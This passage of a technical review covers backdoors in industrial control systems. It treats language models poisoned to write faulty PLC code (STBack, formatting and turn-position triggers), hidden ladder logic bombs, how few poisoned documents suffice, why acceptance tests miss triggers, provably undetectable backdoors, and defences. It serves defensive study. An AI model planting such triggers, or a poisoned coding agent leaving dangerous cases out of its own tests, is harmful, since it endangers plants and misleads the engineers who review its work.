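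The choice of format may therefore matter more than the size of the network. Eight bits are enough for most purposes, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that some models don't fit on the most limited microcontrollers even at that size. They note that other researchers have proposed 4-bit or 2-bit weights in those cases. Those formats leave the most room for a backdoor in the rounding, on the devices least able to run a check.

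## Language models taught to write faulty PLC code

A plant that runs no trained models on its controllers can still be exposed to poisoning if a language model wrote its control logic. The PLC then runs ordinary code with no model weights, but anyone who poisoned the language model may have determined part of what that code does.

### How engineers use these models

An engineer describes a task in ordinary language, such as stopping a pump if no flow appears within ten seconds, and the model returns a program, often in Structured Text. In the simplest setup, the engineer pastes the program into the vendor's software, compiles it and corrects it by hand. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compares 21 ways of wording such requests on 25 real tasks, using Siemens and Beckhoff programming software, and relies on human experts for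 the safety-critical review.

Newer systems automate more of the programming. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an existing PLC project, writes the missing logic, compiles it, runs a test copy with forced inputs, and repairs what fails. The robot maker KUKA has built a version into its engineering software. A typical custom project there took about one person-month to program and debug, and the agent cut development time by an average of 45%. One team finished all the PLC programs for an urgent order in a day. Engineers who receive code this quickly may not know why each line is there, as someone who wrote it line by line usually would.

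KUKA runs two open-weight DeepSeek models on its own computers to keep customers' code and requirements inside the company, but running a model locally doesn't show that it is free of poisoning. Anyone can fine-tune an open model and publish the result under an attractive description. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) consider this attack for ordinary Python code. Benchmark scores would not necessarily reveal the poisoning. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents with success rates of up to 96.2%, and some of the poisoned models beat the clean ones on standard tests.

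Faulty code from one poisoned model can reach many plants because many engineers may use the model, each may write programs for several customers, and engineers tend to reuse function blocks that have worked before. The attacker needs no access to any plant's network or controllers, because each plant's own staff compile, approve and load the faulty program.

An attacker who poisons a public model can reach many plants but can't target particular ones, because the attacker can't know which plants will end up with the model's code.

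### STBack

An, Xiaoxia and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, presented STBack, the first backdoor attack of this kind on models that write PLC code. They produced poisoned programs from six patterns of malicious logic designed for PLCs, then used a three-stage automated process to make the programs less conspicuous. Finally, they fine-tuned language models on requests containing the trigger, each paired with a malicious program that answers it.

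The attack success rate averaged 82.92% across several models. The malicious programs were more than 95% semantically similar to harmless ones and passed quality validation.

Two control programs can be nearly identical and still do opposite things at a critical moment, because reversing one comparison may be enough to keep open a valve that should close. A high similarity score therefore means the fault is hard to notice, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the fault can do. Engineers in a plant also have no harmless version to compare with, since they ask the model for a program when they don't already have one.

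The success rate is the share of requests for which the model wrote a malicious program. To cause an accident, that program would still have to get through review and commissioning, and the plant's safety interlocks may limit what it can do. But the one request in six where the attack fails matters little to an attacker who reaches hundreds of engineers.

#### Who supplies the trigger

Attackers of alarm models and neural controllers usually have to produce the trigger themselves. STBack's trigger is a benign-looking part of the request's meaning. If engineers already ask for such things, they will type the trigger themselves, and the attacker doesn't need to be present.

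An and colleagues also found that existing defences were ineffective against this trigger. That is plausible for any defence that searches a prompt for out-of-place words, since such a request contains none. A defence designed for this kind of trigger might do better. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes one for models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. It runs while the model is generating code and requires no retraining. It is unclear whether it would also work for PLC languages.

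A trigger can also be the formatting style of a developer's existing code. Tran and colleagues tested this kind of trigger because earlier attacks on code models assumed that an attacker could insert text into a developer's prompt, which they considered rarely realistic. Many organisations enforce a formatting style automatically, as did 68% of the 100 leading Python projects they examined. One large coding model, poisoned to leave out checks on input, wrote vulnerable code in 95% of triggered cases. Its scores on ordinary coding tests fell by less than six percentage points, and the attack remained effective against static analysis of the finished code. A similar attack could probably work on PLC code, since PLC programmers also have house styles, but the experiments covered only Python.

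In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the trigger is the position of a message in the conversation, so an engineer would not find it by checking the text of a request. The attack succeeded 98.10% of the time on average across four families of open models, with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

A common trigger increases the attacker's risk of discovery because it puts the fault in more programs. Two plants that compare findings may trace the fault back to the same model.

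### One condition in the prompt, another in the program

Two separate conditions can stand between a poisoned language model and a damaged machine. The trigger in the engineer's request determines whether the model writes a faulty program. A further condition, written into that program, can determine when the fault takes effect. Let $m$ be the poisoned model, $p$ a request and $T(p)$ the same request with the trigger. Write $L_0$ for the correct program and $x_{1:t}$ for everything the PLC has read up to time $t$. Then

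$$m(T(p)) = L, \qquad L(x_{1:t}) = L_0(x_{1:t}) \ \text{ unless } C(x_{1:t}) \text{ holds},$$

where $C$ is the condition inside the program.

The model responds to $T$ once, on the engineer's computer. $C$ may not hold until months later, inside the PLC, when the plant has perhaps stopped using the model. Testers have to find $T$ if they test the language model, but only $C$ if they test the program. Finding $C$ is usually easier because the program is short and readable.

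Because the programs outlast the model, a plant that learns its model was poisoned needs a record of which code came from it.

Some faults have no second condition. *RTL-Breaker* (2024), an early attack on models that design hardware, made a triggered model produce an adder that gave correct sums but used a less efficient circuit. A similar fault in a plant would be a control loop that holds the right temperature but wears out its valve in half the time. The code would pass every correctness test, and staff would probably attribute the wear to the valve itself.

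#### Ladder logic bombs

Programs with a condition like $C$ are older than language models. The ladder logic bombs that Govil and colleagues built by hand in 2017 are an example. The researchers list four kinds of trigger:

- a particular input, such as a certain water level in a tank;
- a sequence of inputs;
- a timer, which can run for days;
- an internal state of the program, such as a fault code.

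Some of the logic bombs halted the PLC, one falsified a sensor reading by a fixed amount, and another secretly recorded process data for someone to collect later. The bombs increased the memory used for data and logic by only 2.6 to 4.1%.

The researchers chose control logic because the firmware beneath it was better protected. The PLC they tested accepted only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and it rejected firmware they tried to install with a substitute certificate. It did not check control logic for a signature. Requiring signatures there too would keep out an intruder, but it would not help against a poisoned language model, because an authorised engineer would sign the faulty program without knowing about the fault.

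The known precedent for dormant control logic is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges. Dantas describes how it injected malicious PLC logic that stayed dormant under inspection and acted only in a precise state of the process. Govil and colleagues regard ladder logic bombs as a generalisation of that attack. Stuxnet shows that someone has used this method to destroy equipment, but it is not a precedent for poisoning a model, because people wrote its code and it got in by compromising the operators' computer. Engineers would install a poisoned coding assistant on the same kind of computer themselves.

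Govil and colleagues tested whether people reading a program would notice hidden bombs. They held a small contest in which teams from universities and industry looked for three bombs. Of the five teams whose results counted, one found all three, one found a single bomb, and three found none. Some participants knew little ladder logic, so experienced plant engineers would presumably do better. But the teams knew that something was hidden, and an engineer reviewing a generated program during routine work would not have that warning.

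### How much poison it takes

The attacker in STBack fine-tunes the model and can therefore use as many poisoned examples as the attack needs. Tran and colleagues, who assume the same kind of attacker, used between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples for each weakness, pairing poisoned samples with benign ones. An outsider who can only put documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them would have serious difficulty getting that many samples into the training data.

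The most relevant result for that outsider comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had a trigger and random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

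The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, the figure from one earlier study, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length, compared with 250, which one person could write.

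#### From gibberish to control code

The 250-document figure does not transfer directly to PLC programs. The experiments tested what Anthropic calls "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". To insert a useful fault in control logic, a model has to write a program that compiles and looks right but is wrong in one place. Teaching it to do that may well take more examples than teaching it to abandon its task and produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

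Their other experiments narrow the gap somewhat because they tested behaviours that require coherent text. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, it made a fine-tuned model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset, even when the researchers increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. None of the experiments involved code with a hidden fault.

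They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

So 250 documents is not a reliable estimate of how many it takes to poison a PLC assistant. But a large training set probably still gives little protection by diluting the poisoned examples. These results suggest that a vendor that fine-tunes an assistant on its customers' programs should worry about the number of programs each customer supplies rather than their share of the data. If the collection holds 100,000 programs, a customer who supplies only 1% of them has still supplied 1,000.

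### Checking the code instead of the model

Defenders have an advantage here because a generated program, unlike a network's weights, is written in a language engineers know. They can read, compile, and run the program, and mathematically prove properties of it.

Compiling is the weakest evidence that a program is correct. Tu and colleagues tested their agent with seven language models on 117 small programming tasks. On average, 99.2% of the programs compiled, but only 72.6% passed formal verification, which here meant satisfying at least 80% of the required properties. On 65 larger tasks set inside plant projects, 89.4% compiled. When the researchers compared the outputs of these programs with those of correct reference programs, the score for agreement was only 52.2 out of 100, counting programs that failed to run as zero.

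Those results come from models that nobody is known to have poisoned. They matter for poisoning because ordinary mistakes make deliberate ones hard to recognize. An engineer who finds a wrong setpoint in generated code will correct it and have no reason to suspect that somebody planted it.

One of the mistakes resembles a logic bomb. A controller in a coking refinery had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. One of the competing systems wrote a program that compiled and handled each case correctly on its own. When both happened at once, the second instruction overwrote the first and left the setpoint at 500. An engineer who tested the two cases separately would have approved the program. *SemaPLC*'s agent made a different mistake, using 2,500 in both cases, and found it by forcing low flow in a test run and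 reading the output.

#### Running the program

Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs tested. A program that passes a replay of recorded plant data may still be faulty, because it can match a recording "only by coincidence", as *Trace2ST* (2026) warns. *Trace2ST* reconstructs lost PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Simpler methods without a language model reproduced the original recordings but scored only 0.40 on recordings held back for testing, compared with 0.94 for the language model's programs. *Trace2ST* therefore adds recordings made specifically to expose differences. Tests for poisoned programs need such recordings too, since normal operation probably won't trigger the fault.

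Running the finished program on the actual controller is part of testing the whole system. This includes fuzzing, which feeds the program large numbers of unusual inputs.

#### Proving properties

Model checking avoids the choice of inputs. The engineer states a property that must always hold, and the checker searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks it. Suppose that two valves, $A$ and $B$, must never be open together. The property is

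$$\neg\big(A_t \wedge B_t\big) \quad \text{for every scan cycle } t.$$

Dantas's checker lets the sensor inputs take any value in each cycle. If some sequence of inputs opens both valves, the checker returns that sequence, which is the bomb's trigger. If none does, it can often prove that the property holds however long the PLC runs. It also limits the number of steps in every loop, so it catches bombs that hang the PLC even if no one has written a property for them.

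On 60 programs from another research group, 30 of which contained bombs, the tool found every bomb and raised no false alarms, though it reached no verdict on one clean program. It also found five versions of a single bomb whose trigger Dantas had disguised in different ways. A simple search for suspicious comparisons with a fixed value found only the undisguised version. Making generated code look innocent therefore doesn't help an attacker against this kind of tool, because it analyzes what the program does.

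The checker found 149 of the 150 bombs in the SWaT collection in a mode that approximates instructions it can't translate exactly. In the stricter mode, which Dantas considers sound, it found 75. All these bombs came from people or a simple generator rather than a poisoned language model, so STBack's programs might be harder or easier to catch.

#### What the specification leaves out

A checker proves only the properties that someone specifies. If the only property is that valves $A$ and $B$ never open together, a program can pass and still leave $A$ open until the tank overflows. Catching that fault requires a second property about the tank level, and a third is needed if the pump must not run dry. Dantas says that a bomb is outside the method's scope if it lets the scan cycle finish and violates no stated property.

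Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, found the same problem in a different kind of code. They audited 883 Python scripts for communicating with PLCs, which language models had written in an earlier study of attacks. In 20.4% of the scripts, or 14.2% by a stricter count, the software library didn't support the intended vendor's controllers. In a smaller balanced sample, 96.6% of the mismatched scripts would have passed an existing type of check for invented libraries and functions, because everything they used was real. That check doesn't test whether a library supports the intended controller.

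Some tools also cannot check certain properties. The verifier that Tu and colleagues used was inconclusive on all 174 properties for programs containing timers. This matters because timers are a classic trigger for ladder logic bombs. Dantas's checker found all 50 timer bombs in both versions of the SWaT collection, so the limitation comes from the verifier rather than from timers themselves. A plant should treat an inconclusive result as a check that has not been done yet. Tu and colleagues likewise count inconclusive properties as failures in their scores.

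The most serious weakness in *SemaPLC* may be that the same agent writes the program, reviews it against the requirement and chooses the scenarios for the test run. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the code and its tests can reflect the same misreading of the requirement, so they scored the results with separate tests that the agent never saw. The risk is greater with a poisoned model, because it could also leave the dangerous case out of its tests. The model does not control the compiler or the test run, and the system discards all earlier results whenever the code changes, but neither safeguard adds a missing test.

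Engineers can avoid this by writing the properties themselves from the plant's list of hazards rather than from the generated program, ideally before anyone has seen the program. A second language model from an unrelated supplier could suggest further test cases. Engineers can also check which lines no test has run. Whether a person or a model wrote the program, an unexecuted branch that nobody can trace to a requirement deserves an explanation before the program goes into a PLC.

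## Why acceptance tests miss a trigger

Before a plant takes delivery of a controller or an alarm system, its engineers run an acceptance test, a set of trials the product must pass. For a trained model, most of the trials use plant recordings that the engineers kept out of training. A model with a backdoor can pass them all, because the recordings show normal operation and the trigger is usually something that doesn't occur then.

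The water-network detector is the clearest case of a trigger that tests on normal data would miss, since its trigger was one of 4,008 combinations of actuator states missing from that data. A benchmark for the code-writing models that An and colleagues poisoned would also miss the trigger unless some of its requests contained it. The robot controller is an exception, because the robot enters the 20 by 20 cm trigger region whenever it docks.

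Testing a model on recordings kept out of training doesn't help expose a trigger if somebody poisoned the recordings before the engineers split them into training and test sets. The test recordings then contain the trigger too, labelled with the attacker's answer, so the test counts the model's wrong response as correct.

### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the states from which engineers draw their tests would activate the trigger. A single random test misses it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

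$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If each test independently has a probability $p$ of hitting the trigger, the chance that $n$ tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is one in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the trigger entirely. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, $(1-p)^n$ must fall to 0.05, which takes about $3/p$ tests, or 3 million.

| Share of tested states that activate the trigger | Chance that 100,000 tests all miss | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
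|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% | 3 billion |
| None | 100% | No number is enough |

By the same formula, an engineer who sees no failures in $n$ tests can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. After 100,000 passes, a trigger could still be present in about three of every 100,000 states. That rate might be acceptable for random faults, but it offers little assurance against a backdoor, because an attacker can make a rare state occur on purpose.

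The last row of the table describes the water-network detector. If every test comes from normal operation and the trigger never occurs there, $p$ is zero and more tests of the same kind will not reveal it.

But $p$ depends on how the engineers choose their tests as well as on the model. If they had set the 12 actuator states at random instead of taking them from records, each test would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of containing the trigger combination, and about 12,300 tests would have given a 95% chance of including it. Random choice works much less well for a trigger that depends on precise values of several sensors, because there are far more possible states.

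### Why running time adds little

Ordinary operation is weaker evidence against a trigger than the number of model evaluations suggests. A PLC with a 10-millisecond scan cycle can evaluate its model 100 times a second, or 8.64 million times a day. If each evaluation counted as an independent test, the formula would give a day of operation only a 0.02% chance of missing a one-in-a-million trigger.

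But the formula assumes independent tests, and successive plant states are nearly identical. In an invented example, a tank takes four hours to fill. The model runs 1.44 million times in that period, and the level rises on average by less than a millionth of the tank's height between runs, so the engineer has in effect observed one filling of the tank. If the plant reaches a meaningfully new state every ten minutes, a day provides 144 tests, and 3 million tests would take 57 years.

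Even that is generous, because a plant keeps returning to the same states. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes the normal data in BATADAL, the dataset used in the water-network experiments, as a one-year simulation. A controller with a 10-millisecond cycle would run its model more than 3 billion times in a year, yet Walita and colleagues found only 88 actuator combinations in their training data. A few more might have appeared briefly between the recorded samples, but a second year of the same routine would probably add very few.

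### Triggers made of a sequence

If a model receives past readings as well as current ones, its trigger can be a sequence in which every individual state is harmless. Many plant models receive some history. The small autoencoder described earlier, for example, takes the last 20 readings. A model that receives only the current readings can't respond to the order of events unless the surrounding program keeps a record for it.

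Sequences make the search much larger. Twelve on/off signals have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible combinations at any one moment. Over five steps, the number of possible histories is

$$(2^{12})^5 = 2^{60} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{18}.$$

A simulator that tested a million histories a second would need about 36,500 years to run them all. Each further step multiplies that time by 4,096.

Engineers can shorten the search by considering only the 88 combinations that the water network uses. That leaves $88^5$, or about 5.3 billion, histories, which the same simulator could test in an hour and a half. This search is worth doing because it can find triggers made of familiar combinations in an unusual order, which a check for unfamiliar combinations would miss. But the search would miss any trigger that includes an unused combination, and it covers only one set of sensor readings. Repeating it with 1,000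 sets would take about two months.

Language models can also have triggers that depend on history. The backdoor in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* depends on a message's position in the conversation, so a test made up of single questions would miss a trigger that fires on a later turn. The backdoor worked 91.73% of the time on average across three dialogue datasets.

### Hits that nobody recognizes

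This calculation assumes that engineers notice the wrong output every time the trigger appears in a test. If they notice only one in five, the chance that a test reveals the trigger falls from $p$ to $p/5$, and the number of tests needed rises from 3 million to 15 million.

Wrong outputs are hardest to recognize in unusual states, where engineers may not know the right one. A misread stop sign is easy to spot, but it is much harder to say whether a valve should be 40% or 55% open during a rare disturbance. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* adds that staff could mistake even a sudden surge for a "freak accident", such as a sensor error. An engineer who sees one odd command in a long test might replace the sensor and rerun the test, and the model would pass if the trigger didn't recur.

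A plant that buys a finished model often doesn't get the training data, so its engineers can't tell which states it covered or look for strange rows that would suggest what to test. The weights don't help them choose tests either. Engineers can list the untested branches in a PLC program but not in a neural network, where the weights that respond to a trigger may also contribute to normal outputs.

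### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better-chosen tests would find many of these triggers, but testing has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out exhaustive search.

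"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a company that trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key, which lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The paper's proofs cover both a tester who can only run the model and one who can also read all its weights.

#### Testers who can only run the model

One backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the model's answer. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

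Random inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so $p$ is practically zero. Choosing test inputs more cleverly doesn't help, because an efficient method for finding a valid signature would also break the signature scheme. Seeing several triggered inputs doesn't enable anyone to make a new one. The construction requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and it works with any classifier.

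The attacker must control the delivered model, because the signature check is an added component. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who reads the model's structure, so an engineer who compared the model with its approved design might notice it, just as they might notice the extra network in the robot controller.

#### Testers who can read the weights

Their stronger result applies to a particular kind of network, with one hidden layer of cosine functions. It classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

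$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The company draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and then trains only the weights $w_i$.

A dishonest company instead picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half for every $i$. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

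The $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without $k$. Telling the difference efficiently would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that underlies post-quantum cryptography. The proof holds even if the tester can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves.

In this version, the attacker controls only the random numbers, and the data and training program can be free of tampering. A customer could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take much more work than the training itself, and that they don't solve the problem when the customer also relies on the company's expertise.

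The theorem doesn't show that having the key helps an attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger alterations to the input of this cosine network. An untampered network of this kind would be just as easy to fool.

#### Extensions to deeper networks

This was mainly a theoretical result for several years, but *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) put the cosine construction into code. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who can edit the weights can also plant provably undetectable backdoors in standard image classifiers.

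Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker changes only how that layer's random numbers are generated. Adding a secret vector to any input then changes the input greatly but leaves the output almost unchanged. In an alarm model, this could make a disturbed plant look like a normal one. No efficient method can find comparable pairs of inputs without the secret vector, so knowing it gives the attacker an advantage.

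If the first layer compresses its input strongly, no test can reliably distinguish the tampered model from an honest one, even with unlimited computing power. The detectable difference is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring some smaller factors, where the first layer has $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. For the small autoencoder, which has 80 inputs and a first layer with 53 outputs, this bound is 0.81, where 1 means that the two models are completely distinguishable. The theorem doesn't cover that autoencoder, because its first layer is trained, but the bound suggests that the guarantee of undetectability would be weak for networks of that size.

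### Why the theorem doesn't cover poisoned data

None of these proofs covers an attacker who can only tamper with training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would not achieve their strong form of undetectability, because statistical methods can often find traces of the poisoning. Choudhary and colleagues also note that poisoning can leave recognizable patterns in a model's internal activity.

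The poisoned plant models described earlier fall far short of the theorem's standard. An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce a model's accuracy, because the reduction would reveal it. The water-network detector's lower recall could have revealed its backdoor in this way.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues more generally that if an attacker can teach a model a trigger rule purely through the labels on its training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule too. The defender can run the same training procedure that learned the rule from the attacker's examples. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

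Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules to decide which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

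| Secret rule | Attacker's model, accuracy on new lists | Defender's model, accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would give 50%. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models under the hard rule largely memorized their training lists but couldn't recognize new triggers, so the attacker had no working backdoor.

This is good evidence against cryptographic backdoors planted through labels, but it doesn't help much with an acceptance test, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and the test fails to produce them. Kaneko also tried getting examples from the poisoned model with an existing search method. That worked well for triggers made of one or two text strings, needed more examples for longer ones, and mostly failed at ten strings. The search also used knowledge of the malicious response, which a plant's engineers usually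 wouldn't have.

The proof also doesn't cover some of the plant cases. It fits the traffic controller fairly well, because the harmful accelerations served as labels. But the water-network autoencoder had no labels, and clean-label attacks don't change the labels. The proof therefore doesn't show that backdoors in these two cases are detectable, though they may well be.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

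Engineers may be able to stop a backdoor from working even if they can't find it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their method avoids asking the model directly about an input that an attacker may have chosen. Suppose the correct valve opening is always half the tank level, and a tampered controller gives the right answer everywhere except at level 40, where it outputs 0 instead of 20. For a linear rule $f$ like this one,

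$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

To check the output for level 40, an engineer can pick a random $r$, say 25, and query the controller at levels 65 and 25. The outputs are 32.5 and 12.5, which differ by 20, the correct output for level 40. The attacker can't predict $r$, so both queries will almost certainly avoid the few tampered states. The published method chooses its random points more carefully, so that each one looks like ordinary data, and combines many outputs.

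This works even against an undetectable backdoor, but only if the correct answers follow a suitable rule. The proofs cover rules that are close to linear or polynomial, and a class of yes/no rules that includes shallow decision trees. An engineer who knows that a process is nearly linear could often use a conventional controller instead, and neural networks are most attractive where no such rule is known.

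Another approach is to run the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and average the outputs. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors found that this works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the outputs for all inputs near a chosen one, so that the average is wrong too. Slight noise on the sensor readings is also unlikely to disrupt a trigger made of pumps switched fully on or off.

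### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

A monitor that runs alongside the model has an easier task than an acceptance tester because it only has to judge whether the current input is a trigger, not search for one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible.

In this setup, the monitor collects examples of the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs and uses them to predict the model's answer to the current input. It raises an alarm if the actual answer differs from the prediction. The monitor makes one prediction from each of several separate sets of examples and takes a majority vote, in case a few sets contain tampered answers.

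Whether the monitor works depends on how varied the possible models are. The usual measure of this variety is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which models of a given type can give every possible combination of yes/no answers. If the backdoor changes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers, the monitor can be reliable only when $d\varepsilon$ is small. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001 for a model type with $d = 1{,}000$. For a model type with $d$ in the millions, $d\varepsilon$ is at least 1, and there is no useful guarantee.

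Limits on computing time also affect whether a monitor can succeed. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient monitor exists for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also prove that no efficient monitor can always succeed for a type of model that can represent any computer circuit of moderate size.

All their positive results assume that the trigger is drawn at random from the same distribution as the ordinary inputs. The attacker must then insert a backdoor for whatever trigger comes up. In an industrial plant, the attacker can choose a trigger that normal operation never produces, such as an impossible pump combination. The monitor would have no similar examples from which to predict the right answer, although a simple list of known combinations would flag the trigger.

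## Tests that examine the training data and the model

Testers can look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the training data or inside the model, so they don't have to find the trigger by chance. Researchers designed most of these tests for image classifiers, which choose one answer from a list. A controller outputs a continuous value, and an alarm model may have been trained only on normal data. A plant would therefore have to adapt many of the tests, and some can't be used at all.

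The largest organized trial of such tests is TrojAI, a US government programme that also covered malware detectors and simple reinforcement-learning agents. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. A much smaller study, *Quantization Blindspots*, ran five well-known tests side by side, and its settings give an idea of what each test requires.

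### Screening the training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need the training data and a model trained on it. The tester runs every training example through the model and records the values in the last layer before the output, which are called the example's representation. Both tests assume that the model uses different features to classify poisoned examples than clean ones, so the poisoned examples' representations form a separate group. With an image classifier, the tester looks at one class at a time. Most pictures labelled "speed limit" show that sign, while the poisoned ones show a different sign with a sticker on it.

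Activation clustering splits the representations in each class into two groups with a standard algorithm, k-means. Because k-means always returns two groups, the tester then has to judge whether the split is real. The usual measure is the silhouette score, which for one example is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are well apart, and a score near 0 means that the split is arbitrary. *Quantization Blindspots* flagged a class if the score was above 0.15 and the smaller group was a sizeable minority.

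Spectral signatures look for the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most. Each example then gets the score

$$\tau(x) = \big((h(x)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is its representation and $\bar h$ is the average. The tester removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

This works only if the poison causes more variation than anything else in the data. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and their average representation is a distance $\Delta$ from that of the rest. The gap adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ along the line between the two groups. For $v$ to point along that line, this added variance must roughly exceed $\sigma^2$, the largest ordinary variance in any direction. $\Delta$ must therefore be more than about $3.3\sigma$ at 10% poisoning and about $10\sigma$ at 1%. About 1% of the pairs in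 the traffic controller's training data were poisoned, which may be one reason two standard detection methods failed to find them.

Plant data makes this harder because its ordinary variation is large. Pumps switch on and off, and day differs from night. For an image classifier, looking at one class at a time removes much of this variation, but a controller has no classes. Running k-means on a whole plant log would probably produce two well-separated groups, "pump on" and "pump off", rather than separate poisoned data from clean data.

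Engineers could work around this by sorting the examples into bands by command, such as valve openings of 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and screening each band separately. In the traffic controller's data, one band would contain both clean examples of gentle acceleration on an open road and poisoned examples in which the car is close behind a slower one. These tests were designed for that kind of mixture. For an alarm model trained on unlabelled data, engineers could sort the examples by operating mode instead.

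Simpler checks on the raw data may do better than either test. Counting actuator combinations would expose the water-network trigger without any representations. For the trigger made of two flow meters, a program could compute the correlation for each of the 1,275 pairs of signals in every hour of data and flag pairs that depart from their usual relation. Engineers would not have to guess which pairs to plot. The program needs a strict threshold, because if each pair had a one in 1,000 chance of a false flag in any hour, engineers would get about 30 false flags a day.

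All these checks take little computing. The representation tests run the model over the data once, which is a small job on an ordinary computer for the 48,107 rows of the water-network training set. Getting the data from a supplier will probably be harder than running the checks.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse needs the model and a few clean inputs, but not the training data. It assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut. Turning any picture whatever into a "stop sign" normally takes a large change, but if stop signs are the attacker's target, a small patch is enough. The tester therefore looks for the smallest patch that works for each class $k$:

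$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \|m\odot\delta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta\big)=k \ \text{ for all clean inputs } x.$$

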